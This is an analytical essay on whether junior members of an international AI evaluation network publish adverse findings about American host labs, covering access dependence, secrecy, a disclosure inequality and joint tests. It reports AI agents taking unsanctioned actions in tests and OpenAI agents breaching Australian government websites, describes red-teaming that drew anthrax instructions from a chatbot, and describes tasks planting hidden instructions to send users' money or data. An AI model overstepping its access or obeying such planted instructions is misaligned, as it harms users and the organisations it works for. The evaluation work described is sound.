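# Suppressed dissent among junior partners in international AI evaluation networks

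## The institutes, their network and why one might stay silent

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff look for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as the ability to help with weapons or hacking, and for ways around the models' safeguards. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Most of the ten members rely on American companies to let them test new models before release, and those companies are subject to the authority of the United States government.

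That reliance makes most members junior partners. A junior partner is a state or institute that depends on another for access, information or protection, however skilled its staff. The dominant partner is the state that controls what the junior partner depends on, and the host lab is the company that owns the model under test. An adverse finding is a result that contradicts the stated position of the dominant partner or host lab, or harms its interests. It is still unclear whether a junior partner in AI evaluation will publish an adverse finding. Intelligence services, telecommunications security reviewers and aviation regulators have faced similar decisions for much longer, and have left a fuller record of what they did.

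### What an institute does

Britain and the United States launched the first two institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release models. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

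An evaluation starts from a type of harm. The original British list had four: misuse by criminals or weapons makers, effects on society such as manipulation, weak safeguards, and loss of control, where a model deceives its operators or copies itself without permission. The AI Security Institute uses three main methods. Automated benchmarks test a model on hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model at length. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, people who stand in for likely users attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers measure how much it improved their performance.

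*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a red-teaming session that reporters watched in London. Four staff members asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

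AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Britain therefore has a larger testing operation than the United States, even though it is the junior partner.

### The Network and its change of name

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, committed the signatories to advancing the science of AI safety and making their institutes' work compatible. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Germany and Italy signed the statement, but that in September Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, named Kenya as the final initial member instead. The ten initial members are Australia,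 Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China has a similar institute but is not a member.

The Seoul Statement listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and developing tests together, but imposed no specific duties. Before the first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network had no formal procedure for choosing members or making decisions. They thought it was better described as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. The Network therefore had no rule that required a member to publish an adverse finding or protected a member that did.

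American officials have been frank about their national interest in the Network. CSIS had urged Washington to lead it partly because the resulting practices would mostly affect American companies. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It credits CAISI with founding the Network, although in 2024 the office was still the US AI Safety Institute, and commits CAISI to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

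Until December 2025 the Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members adopted the present name at a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the new name as a change of focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain had already removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States had done the same in June. The sequence suggests that the new name followed a political shift in the two largest AI programmes among the members, but it does not show that Washington asked for the change, and neither government's announcement mentions such a request.

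At the same meeting, Britain became the Network's coordinator, a role that consists of convening members and drafting documents. In February 2026, Britain undertook in the AI Security Institute's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* to turn the members' shared lessons into detailed guidance during the year. Members met again in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. It covers how to define the aim of a test, choose benchmarks, compare results fairly, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. Coordinating gives Britain influence over how members test, but the published description of the role gives it no power to decide which results another member releases.

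The members accept the principle that evaluators should report their methods, choices and uncertainties clearly enough for others to repeat the work. But in the same February post, they listed a harder question about publication, "what should be shared", as unresolved.

### Access by consent

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of developers, and only legislation could change that. In *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, Hersey (2025) reported the institute's director as saying that companies cooperate because they want to learn about dangers in their own software. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that none of the first institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan can order a company to pause a release,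 so their influence depends on political support at home and cooperation from industry.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, called in July 2026 for a regulator with power to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended Britain's voluntary system that summer but declined to rule out legislation. The European Union is already an exception among the ten, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to general-purpose models for evaluation and to fine a provider that refuses.

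Dependence also varies with the model. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, and any institute can download and test these open-weight models without asking permission. Anyone can buy access to most commercial models after release. Access for pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the developer releases a model, is harder to get, as is access to versions without the usual safeguards or to the model's internal workings. An institute without early access can still find flaws, but its evidence comes too late to affect the release.

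*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who can exercise their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, funds and model access. The practical ability to run and repeat tests supports this independence, as does enough continuity to keep testing as new models appear. An institute can meet some of these conditions but not others. Kenya's has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but the researchers found no public record of dedicated computing power.

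The claim in the same paper that matters most for silence comes from the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker. She argues that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. The claim is plausible, but it comes from work on academic research. The data that Adan and colleagues collected, including their coding of the Network's joint exercises, cover who designed and ran each test, so they can establish dependence but not whether anyone withheld a finding.

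A foreign institute depends on both its American host lab and the US government, which can tell the lab to stop cooperating. In September 2026, the government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". Access returned after 17 days.

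### Four situations that look the same from outside

A national institute that publishes nothing about a company's new model may never have tested it, because the company refused, staff were busy, or the model seemed unimportant. It may have tested the model and found nothing of note, or found a serious flaw and kept the result to itself. Or it may have reported the flaw privately to the developer, who may or may not have fixed it.

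A member of the public usually cannot tell these apart. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied in writing that, for commercial and security reasons, the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, and that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Officials have released totals, such as the one in MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, which included an OpenAI model. Readers can learn from these totals how often the institute tests, but usually not whether it tested a particular model.

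Withholding means keeping back a finding one already has, whether through silence, delay or softened wording. From the public's side, it also includes telling only the developer, but private reporting deserves separate treatment because it can remove the danger. The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally reports privately. Its experts look for weaknesses through voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes these collaborations as a way to strengthen the companies' safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that the companies try to fix what his staff find and then report back.

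A private report is weak because its recipient decides what happens next. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asserted that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the product anyway. The minister who replied confirmed that the institute had tested both models and advised British companies on the risks, but she neither confirmed nor denied the rest. If the assertion was right, a private warning had reached Anthropic without stopping the release. The public had no official way to check whether it was right.

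### Good reasons for secrecy

Much of this secrecy is justified. Publishing a recipe for a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a chatbot wrote it. If a red team publishes prompts that defeat a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed the flaw, attackers can use them. Computer security specialists long ago settled on a practice for such cases, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes.

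Tests can also lose their value once they are public, because a developer may train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. techUK (2024), a British trade body, reported that AISI kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security material.

Adan, Guest and Araujo noted in 2024 that results on cyberattacks touch national security, so a government might withhold them from some or all of the Network. They also warned that companies might be less willing to agree to tests if they knew the results would be shared. These concerns deserve different weight. Keeping an attack method from hostile states protects the public directly, whereas keeping a result quiet to maintain a company's cooperation protects the institute's access, which helps the public only if the institute later uses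 it well.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's institute that evaluators be as open as they can about a test's purpose and method, and practise "selective disclosure" of the rest. They would withhold such things as chemical, biological or cyber datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Because only particular material would be secret, an institute could say that it had tested a named model, found a serious weakness and told the developer, without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

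The New York Times agreed, on safety grounds, not to name the chatbot that had given an anthrax recipe, and attackers can learn where to look from a name alone. But such secrecy should end, or at least lessen, once the developer has fixed the problem. If an institute still says nothing a year later, its silence needs another explanation.

### The choice to publish

A simple inequality sets out the choice that faces an institute with an adverse finding. Let *b* be the benefit of publishing it: users can protect themselves, other developers learn of the fault, and the company has more reason to act. Let *V* be the value of the institute's future access to models. Let *q* be the amount by which publication raises the chance of losing that access. The expected cost of publishing is then *q* multiplied by *V*, and the institute publishes if

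*b* > *qV*.

Suppose *b* = 2 and *V* = 20, in the same unit. If publishing raises the chance of losing access by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 1, which is less than *b*, so the institute publishes. If it raises the chance by 15 points, the expected loss is 3 and the institute stays silent. The institute stays silent once *q* exceeds *b*/*V* = 2/20, or 10%.

The figures are invented, but the structure of the calculation shows why an institute might stay silent even if nobody threatens it. *q* is the officials' own estimate, and they may form it from a remark at a meeting or from another institute's experience. A small risk can also outweigh a considerable benefit, because one finding concerns one model, while *V* covers every model that the institute hopes to test for years to come. Even an official who cares only about public safety may choose silence, reasoning that ten future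 tests will protect more people than one publication.

Private reporting lowers the threshold further. Suppose that telling the developer privately carries no risk and secures 1.5 of the 2 units of benefit, because the developer repairs the flaw. Publication then adds only 0.5, so the institute will publish only if *q* is below 0.5/20, or 2.5%.

The first of two good objections is that *q* may be very small. AISI's own director says developers want the tests, and a company that shut out a government institute after a critical report would draw attention to the report. AISI has also published unwelcome results about named models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes one set from July 2026, when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs. AISI identified no real-world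 harm. The institute therefore doesn't hide every adverse finding, but the example doesn't show how the published results compare with the unpublished ones, and a report covering two rival companies singles out neither.

An institute risks even less by issuing a general warning. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish the letter. The warning was grave, and writing it took some independence. But the passages Burnham read concerned the whole industry and did not accuse any host lab of releasing a flawed product, so the warning is weak evidence of what the institute would do if it found such a flaw.

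The second objection is that *V* can change, because the public's share of it depends on what the institute does with its access. If the institute withholds every result that might offend, that share shrinks to the value of private reports, which weakens the case for staying silent to protect access. An official inside the institute may disagree, since early access also brings prestige, recruits and influence within government.

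The inequality also shows what reformers could change. A legal right of access reduces *q*, at least where the threat comes from the company. A second source of models, or greater use of open-weight ones, reduces *V*. A duty to publish takes the decision away from the institute, but may make the host lab more reluctant to let it in.

### The fear of abandonment

A foreign ministry weighs the risks differently, because a government can lose more than early access to models. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described the underlying fear, abandonment, in "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984). In his sense, an ally abandons its partner if it leaves the alliance, joins the other side, or stays but fails to help when its partner expects help. The opposite danger is entrapment, in which a state is drawn into a conflict over an ally's interests that it does not share, or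 shares only in part. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, since a state that shows great loyalty is less likely to lose its ally but more likely to be drawn into that ally's conflicts.

For a junior partner in AI testing, abandonment would begin with losing access to early models. It could spread to cooperation unrelated to AI, such as shared intelligence, which the supplying state already controls by requiring its consent before anyone passes it on. Ministers considering the whole relationship will set *V* higher than the head of an institute would. If they set it at 100 instead of 20, and the benefit of publishing is still 2, the threshold falls from 10% to 2%. Technical staff may therefore publish a finding that ministers would withhold.

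The parallel with entrapment is looser. If an institute keeps quiet about a flaw while the dominant partner calls the model safe, it lends its reputation to a judgement it does not share.

Snyder was writing about military alliances, in which an abandoned state might face an enemy alone. Officials have less reason to fear going a few months without access to a new model. The comparison is still useful because Snyder stressed that the partner less dependent on the alliance has more bargaining power. The United States would also lose something by shutting Britain out, because AISI is the larger testing body and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Kenya's institute has no comparable service to withdraw. If fear of abandonment drives silence, it should most affect the members that contribute least to the exchange, although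 some of them have little early access to lose.

### What readers can infer from silence

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and can choose whether to reveal it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed what happens when buyers know the seller is informed, and the seller can prove the quality at no cost but cannot lie. Sellers of the best goods reveal their quality, because buyers would otherwise assume those goods were average. Buyers then infer that the silent sellers have something less than the best and lower their estimate, so the next-best sellers gain by revealing their quality too. This continues until only sellers of the worst goods have any reason to stay silent, and buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst goods.

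Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how company managers can withhold bad news when investors cannot tell whether they have any information. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who knows nothing. Investors mark the company down for its silence, but only part of the way, because the manager might have nothing to report.

An AI institute resembles Dye's manager, except that the institute decides whether to publish and the host lab gains from a favourable impression. The theory applies to the extent that the institute protects the lab's reputation to keep its own access.

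Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious flaw. An institute tests 60 of the 100, chosen without regard to quality, and detects every flaw in them, so it finds 18 flawed models and 42 clean ones. It publishes the clean results and withholds the adverse ones. The public then has no results for 58 models, because the institute never tested 40 and withheld its results on 18. Of the 40 untested models, 12 are flawed. In total, 30 of the 58 models without published results are flawed, or 52%, compared with 30% of all the models.

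A reader who understood this policy would raise the estimated chance of a flaw from 30% to 52% on seeing no result. This warning is real but vague. The other 28 models without results are clean, and their developers come under suspicion only because nobody tested them.

Suppose the public knew which models the institute had tested. Because the institute publishes every clean result, silence about a tested model would prove a flaw. A list of tested models would therefore expose all 18 withheld findings, even without scores. For an untested model, the chance of a flaw would stay at 30%.

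More testing has a similar though weaker effect, because when fewer models are untested, a missing result is more likely to be one the institute withheld. If the institute tested 90 of the 100 models and kept to the same policy, 37 would have no published result, and 30 of those (81%) would be flawed.

Silence from real institutes is harder to interpret, because they also withhold clean results. In the table, 30 of every 100 models are still flawed and 60 are still tested. Only what the institute publishes is different.

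| What the institute publishes | Models with no published result | Flawed share of those models | Flawed share of models that readers know it tested, with no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 40% | 30% | No such models |
| Every clean result and half the adverse ones | 49% | 43% | 100% |
| Every clean result and no adverse ones | 58% | 52% | 100% |
| Half the clean results and no adverse ones | 79% | 38% | 46% |
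| Half of each | 70% | 30% | 30% |

An institute that conceals every flaw can make its silence look more innocent by also withholding some of its clean results. If it releases half of them, a reader who knows that it tested a model and sees no report should put the chance of a flaw at 46%, rather than the 100% that would follow if it released them all. Routine confidentiality has this effect even if the officials who impose it don't want to hide anything. In the last row, secrecy doesn't depend on the result, so a reader can learn nothing about the result from silence.

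AISI publishes selectively and does not release a full list of its tests, so readers can't draw a firm conclusion from its silence on a given model. A list of tested models would help, as would a public rule, set before testing starts, for which results the institute will release and when. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, makes a similar request of independent evaluators whom companies invite inside, asking them to be open about their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the terms on which they work.

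A report with visible redactions is easier to interpret than silence. At the committee hearing on 30 November 2026, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne could raise this with the prime minister because the evaluator had published a report and anyone could see that parts of it were missing.

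## The network's joint tests and what smaller institutes publish

Members of the Network have published three joint tests of AI models, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. A shared report would be a natural place for a junior partner to contradict another institute or a developer, since several teams test the same model and can see where their results differ. The three reports contain plenty of disagreement, but nearly all of it concerns how to measure a model. After the first exercise, the institutes also stopped publishing scores under the models' names.

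### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, just before the Network's first meeting. They chose Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B so they could test it without the company's permission. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the exercise as a proof of concept meant to explore methods, not to produce new safety results. The teams used public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. They acknowledged that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to tell leading models apart.

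Their scores still differed on the mathematics test. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then shared their code, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to how their software extracted each final answer and limited the length of the model's responses. Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the institutes published both the old and new figures.

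The gap on the reading test remained because it came from deliberate choices. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The team reported a score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The institutes published all three scores with the settings used for each.

Singapore revised its mathematics score after the teams found a specific technical cause for the discrepancy. The revision brought the score almost exactly to the American figure, which could be read as deference, but Britain, which reported no revision, finished further from the United States than Singapore did on both tests. Little was at stake, since nobody's standing depended on how well Llama did school arithmetic.

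The members also discussed agreeing in advance on how to report negative results. In science, a negative result is usually an experiment that fails to show an expected effect, so such an agreement might not cover bad news about a company's product.

### Two named models, anonymous scores

In the pilot, Llama did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, and members concluded that native speakers could improve such tests. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which had one strand on languages and another on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first strand. The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The full set of 699 English prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and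 jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

Singapore ran every prompt through both models. A third model judged each response acceptable or unacceptable. Native speakers at the institutes judged the same responses, and their verdict overrode the third model's when the two differed. On average, the native speakers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's.

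The report names both models but labels their scores "Model A" and "Model B", so readers can't tell from it whether the French or the American company did worse. The labels gave the companies little protection, because both models are open-weight and Singapore put the prompts online. Anyone with enough computing power could rerun the prompts and probably work out which model was which. If the institutes chose anonymity before they saw the scores, readers can't infer anything about the scores from that choice.

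The judge's mistakes received more attention than the models'. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed about responses in which a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt was a question about whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, while the human marker rejected it for helping.

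Smaller institutes criticised the exercise in sections they wrote themselves. Canada's analysts had translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but assessed the answers as Hong Kong immigrants in Canada would, under Canadian law. This made some prompts meant to test misuse harmless, including one about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The analysts "strongly advise" allowing for such differences in later exercises and blame the judge model for the most serious problems they found.

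Korea's analysts reported that their four human reviewers often disagreed, and that some reversed their own decisions on a second look. They proposed a graded scale instead of two labels. They also found that the models were easier to trick in Korean. Of the 127 cases where the English and Korean responses differed in substance, the trick had worked only in Korean in 98 and only in English in 29.

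Junior partners will therefore criticize a joint test in the joint report. But Singapore designed and ran this test, and Canada and Korea did not depend on Singapore for access to American models.

### Agents without names

Nine members took part in the third exercise, all except the United States. Korea AISI had outlined a schedule from April to July 2025, and in June the US government turned its AI safety institute into CAISI. The change may have made it harder for the United States to take part, but the timing alone doesn't explain the absence. American work still shaped the exercise, because the cybersecurity strand used CAISI's version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges.

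*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks for a user. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as creating a fake identity and applying for a social security number. Others were innocent, but the agent would come across a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger.

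The agents in the third exercise behaved safely less often than the chatbots in the second. Averaged across languages, Model A passed about 46% of the tasks and Model B about 23%. Even the best results for any one model and type of risk were only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the second exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, and each figure in the third comes from a single run, so the comparison suggests that the agents were less safe but doesn't reliably show by how much.

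This time the institutes used two judge models and kept the models' verdicts separate from the human markers' worksheets, because participants in the previous round had worried that markers might follow the judge. One judge disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient. In one case the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign.

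France and Korea also ran their own tests. France's team pointed out that Singapore's instructions had the judge identify the type of task, although the testers already knew it. The team wrote a shorter version and tried it on a model it hosted itself. Korea's team ran Model A at eleven randomness settings and then tested six open-weight models of different sizes. The larger versions usually behaved more safely, with one exception in the fraud tasks that the team could not explain. Seah and colleagues reported this work as lessons about method and left it out of the main safety findings.

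The report names none of these models. It says only that Model A is large and closed and that Model B is smaller and open-weight. The cybersecurity strand used two open-weight models called E and F. Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, reduced Model E's success rate and left Model F's unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, says that Model F's rate fell and Model E's was unaffected. Someone probably swapped the two letters, but an outsider can't rerun the test to check without knowing which models they stand for.

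The second and third exercises can't show whether a junior partner would publish an adverse finding about a host lab, because they didn't name the models they tested. However bad the score, a result for "Model A" harms no company's interests and contradicts no claim that a reader could look up. The first exercise named its model, so it could in principle have shown this, but the institutes had chosen tests on which an embarrassing result was unlikely.

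### Who designed the tests and who ran them

The joint reports reveal more about dependence. Adan and colleagues coded the role of every participating institute in each exercise, which gave them 29 records. They distinguished two kinds of authority, either of which an institute can have without the other. An institute has design authority if it decides what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority if it controls the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs.

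They also divided design authority into two kinds. An institute has framework authority if it sets the rules of an evaluation, such as the definition of harm and the scoring method. It has only content authority if it contributes tasks or languages under someone else's rules. Their counts in the table below leave out any exercise whose report doesn't mention the institute's role.

| Institute | Ran models | Led the exercise or a strand | Led or designed new parts |
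|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

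Only 22 of the 29 records document the institute's role, because the report on the pilot names just the three leaders. In eight of the 22, the institute led the exercise or one of its strands, and it ran models in all eight. This is unsurprising, since leading almost by definition involves running models. Institutes ran models in five of the other 14. Japan's case is also weaker than the others, because Japan repeated tests in Japanese while Singapore carried out the main ones.

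Among the institutes that did not lead, Australia repeated the Mandarin tests in the second exercise and ran hacking tests in the third. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran models only in the third. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff marked and analysed responses in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Four institutes that did not lead the third exercise contributed substantially to its design, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run a model. Canada is a rich country and did much the same translating, marking and analysing as Kenya, so national income can't fully explain how the work was divided.

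The distinction affects dissent because an institute that only marks transcripts can object to a label but can't show that a different setting would have changed the answer. In the pilot, the problem with Singapore's mathematics score emerged because three teams had run the same test. If Singapore had run it alone and sent the answers out for marking, the others might have had nothing to compare with the 89.9%.

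Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. Where African researchers controlled the design but not the infrastructure, they had at most partial independence. In two projects, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African collection of labelled tweets, they controlled both and had a high level of independence. Adan and colleagues concede that the link is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

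In the third exercise the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the researchers connect this with the weak position of the countries where people speak those languages. This connection is less secure, because in the second exercise the worst disagreement was in Japanese, the language of a co-leader, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages above 5%. The researchers say their records can't establish a cause.

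The researchers also qualify their main finding. "Not documented" means that a report doesn't mention a role, and reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The documents don't show whether an institute was unable to run models or preferred to do something else, and Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement. Three researchers agreed on each code through discussion and did not measure how often their separate judgements matched. They plan to interview participants about how the roles came about.

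The Singaporean and British institutes held most of the infrastructure. The records therefore show smaller members depending on two other junior partners rather than directly on the United States. Two of the remedies that Adan and colleagues propose would make dissent easier. Every participant would receive model access and computing power directly, and would be free to publish separately and keep using the datasets and tools it helped build.

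### What the members advise about conflicting results

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on a draft from NIST. It covers automated tests of what a model can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents, the interpretation of results, or red-teaming, which is how institutes discover that a company's safeguards don't work.

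Within those limits, the advice on replication is thorough. The members want evaluators to keep full logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and any judge model, along with the model version, hosting company, settings and exact code version. They also want evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of questions, take the final score from another, and report how uncertain that score is. With such records, a second institute could find out why its result differed. But the members ask evaluators only to keep the logs, not to publish them or give them to another institute.

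The members advise evaluators to check early that their scores are broadly consistent with the developer's or with other published evaluations, and to investigate any substantial discrepancy. They advise this because a hosting company may serve a degraded version of a model, and an unexpectedly low score is often the first sign.

The check can also bias the results. An evaluator who looks for errors only when a score differs from the developer's claim will correct errors that make the developer look bad and miss those that produce the expected figure. Over many tests, published results would drift towards the developers' claims.

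The drift may be small in practice, because the members suggest making the comparison on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly on average will get at least one of five wrong about 41% of the time, so a sample that small can reveal a badly broken set-up but not a modest disagreement.

The guide covers how to investigate a discrepancy, but not what an evaluator should do if the discrepancy remains, how two institutes should report conflicting results, or whether either must publish. Its glossary describes preregistration, in which evaluators approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model. Preregistration would make a missing result noticeable if the evaluator also made the plan public.

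Canada's institute dealt with publication more directly. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes selective disclosure and asks evaluators to declare their relationship with the developer so that readers can allow for bias. Under the proposal, the public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments could see more sensitive material, and the developer might need full details of a weakness to repair it. Canada would also let evaluators pass jailbreak methods to the Network's members.

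If institutes followed this advice, several governments would learn of a finding even when the public saw only an outline, and the developer would no longer be the only outsider who knew. But the advice covers what to put in a report and does not require any institute to issue one.

### What the smaller institutes publish alone

Canada's post was one of several that members published under their own names around the Seoul meeting in July 2026. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers testing finished applications as well as the models inside them. France's institute wrote about working with limited resources. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, it advises first settling which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step, and beginning with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

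Australia's government institute issued its first publication in August 2026. It commissioned the work from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, according to Gradient's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, describes it as research on what can go wrong when one organisation's agents deal with those of its partners, suppliers and customers.

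All four publications cover methods or a general class of system, so none required an institute to contradict a developer's account of a particular model. Their subjects also do not bring the institutes into conflict with the US government, which, in NIST's words, wants the Network's technical practices to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Japan, South Korea and Kenya wrote analyses of their own languages for the joint reports. These analyses come closest to a separate voice within the joint work, but they use the same anonymous labels as everyone else's.

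These publications are an incomplete record of the seven institutes' work. Some institutes publish mainly in their own languages for readers at home, so an evaluation of a named model could appear in Japanese or Korean and never reach the Network's English-language pages. The publications do show that the work the smaller members present internationally is mostly about methods.

### Australia and the OpenAI agents

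An incident in 2026 gave one smaller institute an obvious occasion to speak about an American company. In June, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites while the company was training and evaluating them. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, but did not reach individuals' medical records. Officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed them in September and called what had happened "obviously unacceptable".

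OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the government's readiness for such events in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which also covers cooperation with AI companies and their duty to report. The Australian AI Safety Institute appears to have made no public statement about the incident.

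That silence is weak evidence that the institute withheld anything. The institute could not have withheld a finding in July or August if OpenAI had not yet told the government. After the prime minister spoke, it had nothing left to reveal unless it had done its own investigation. It may also have advised ministers in private.

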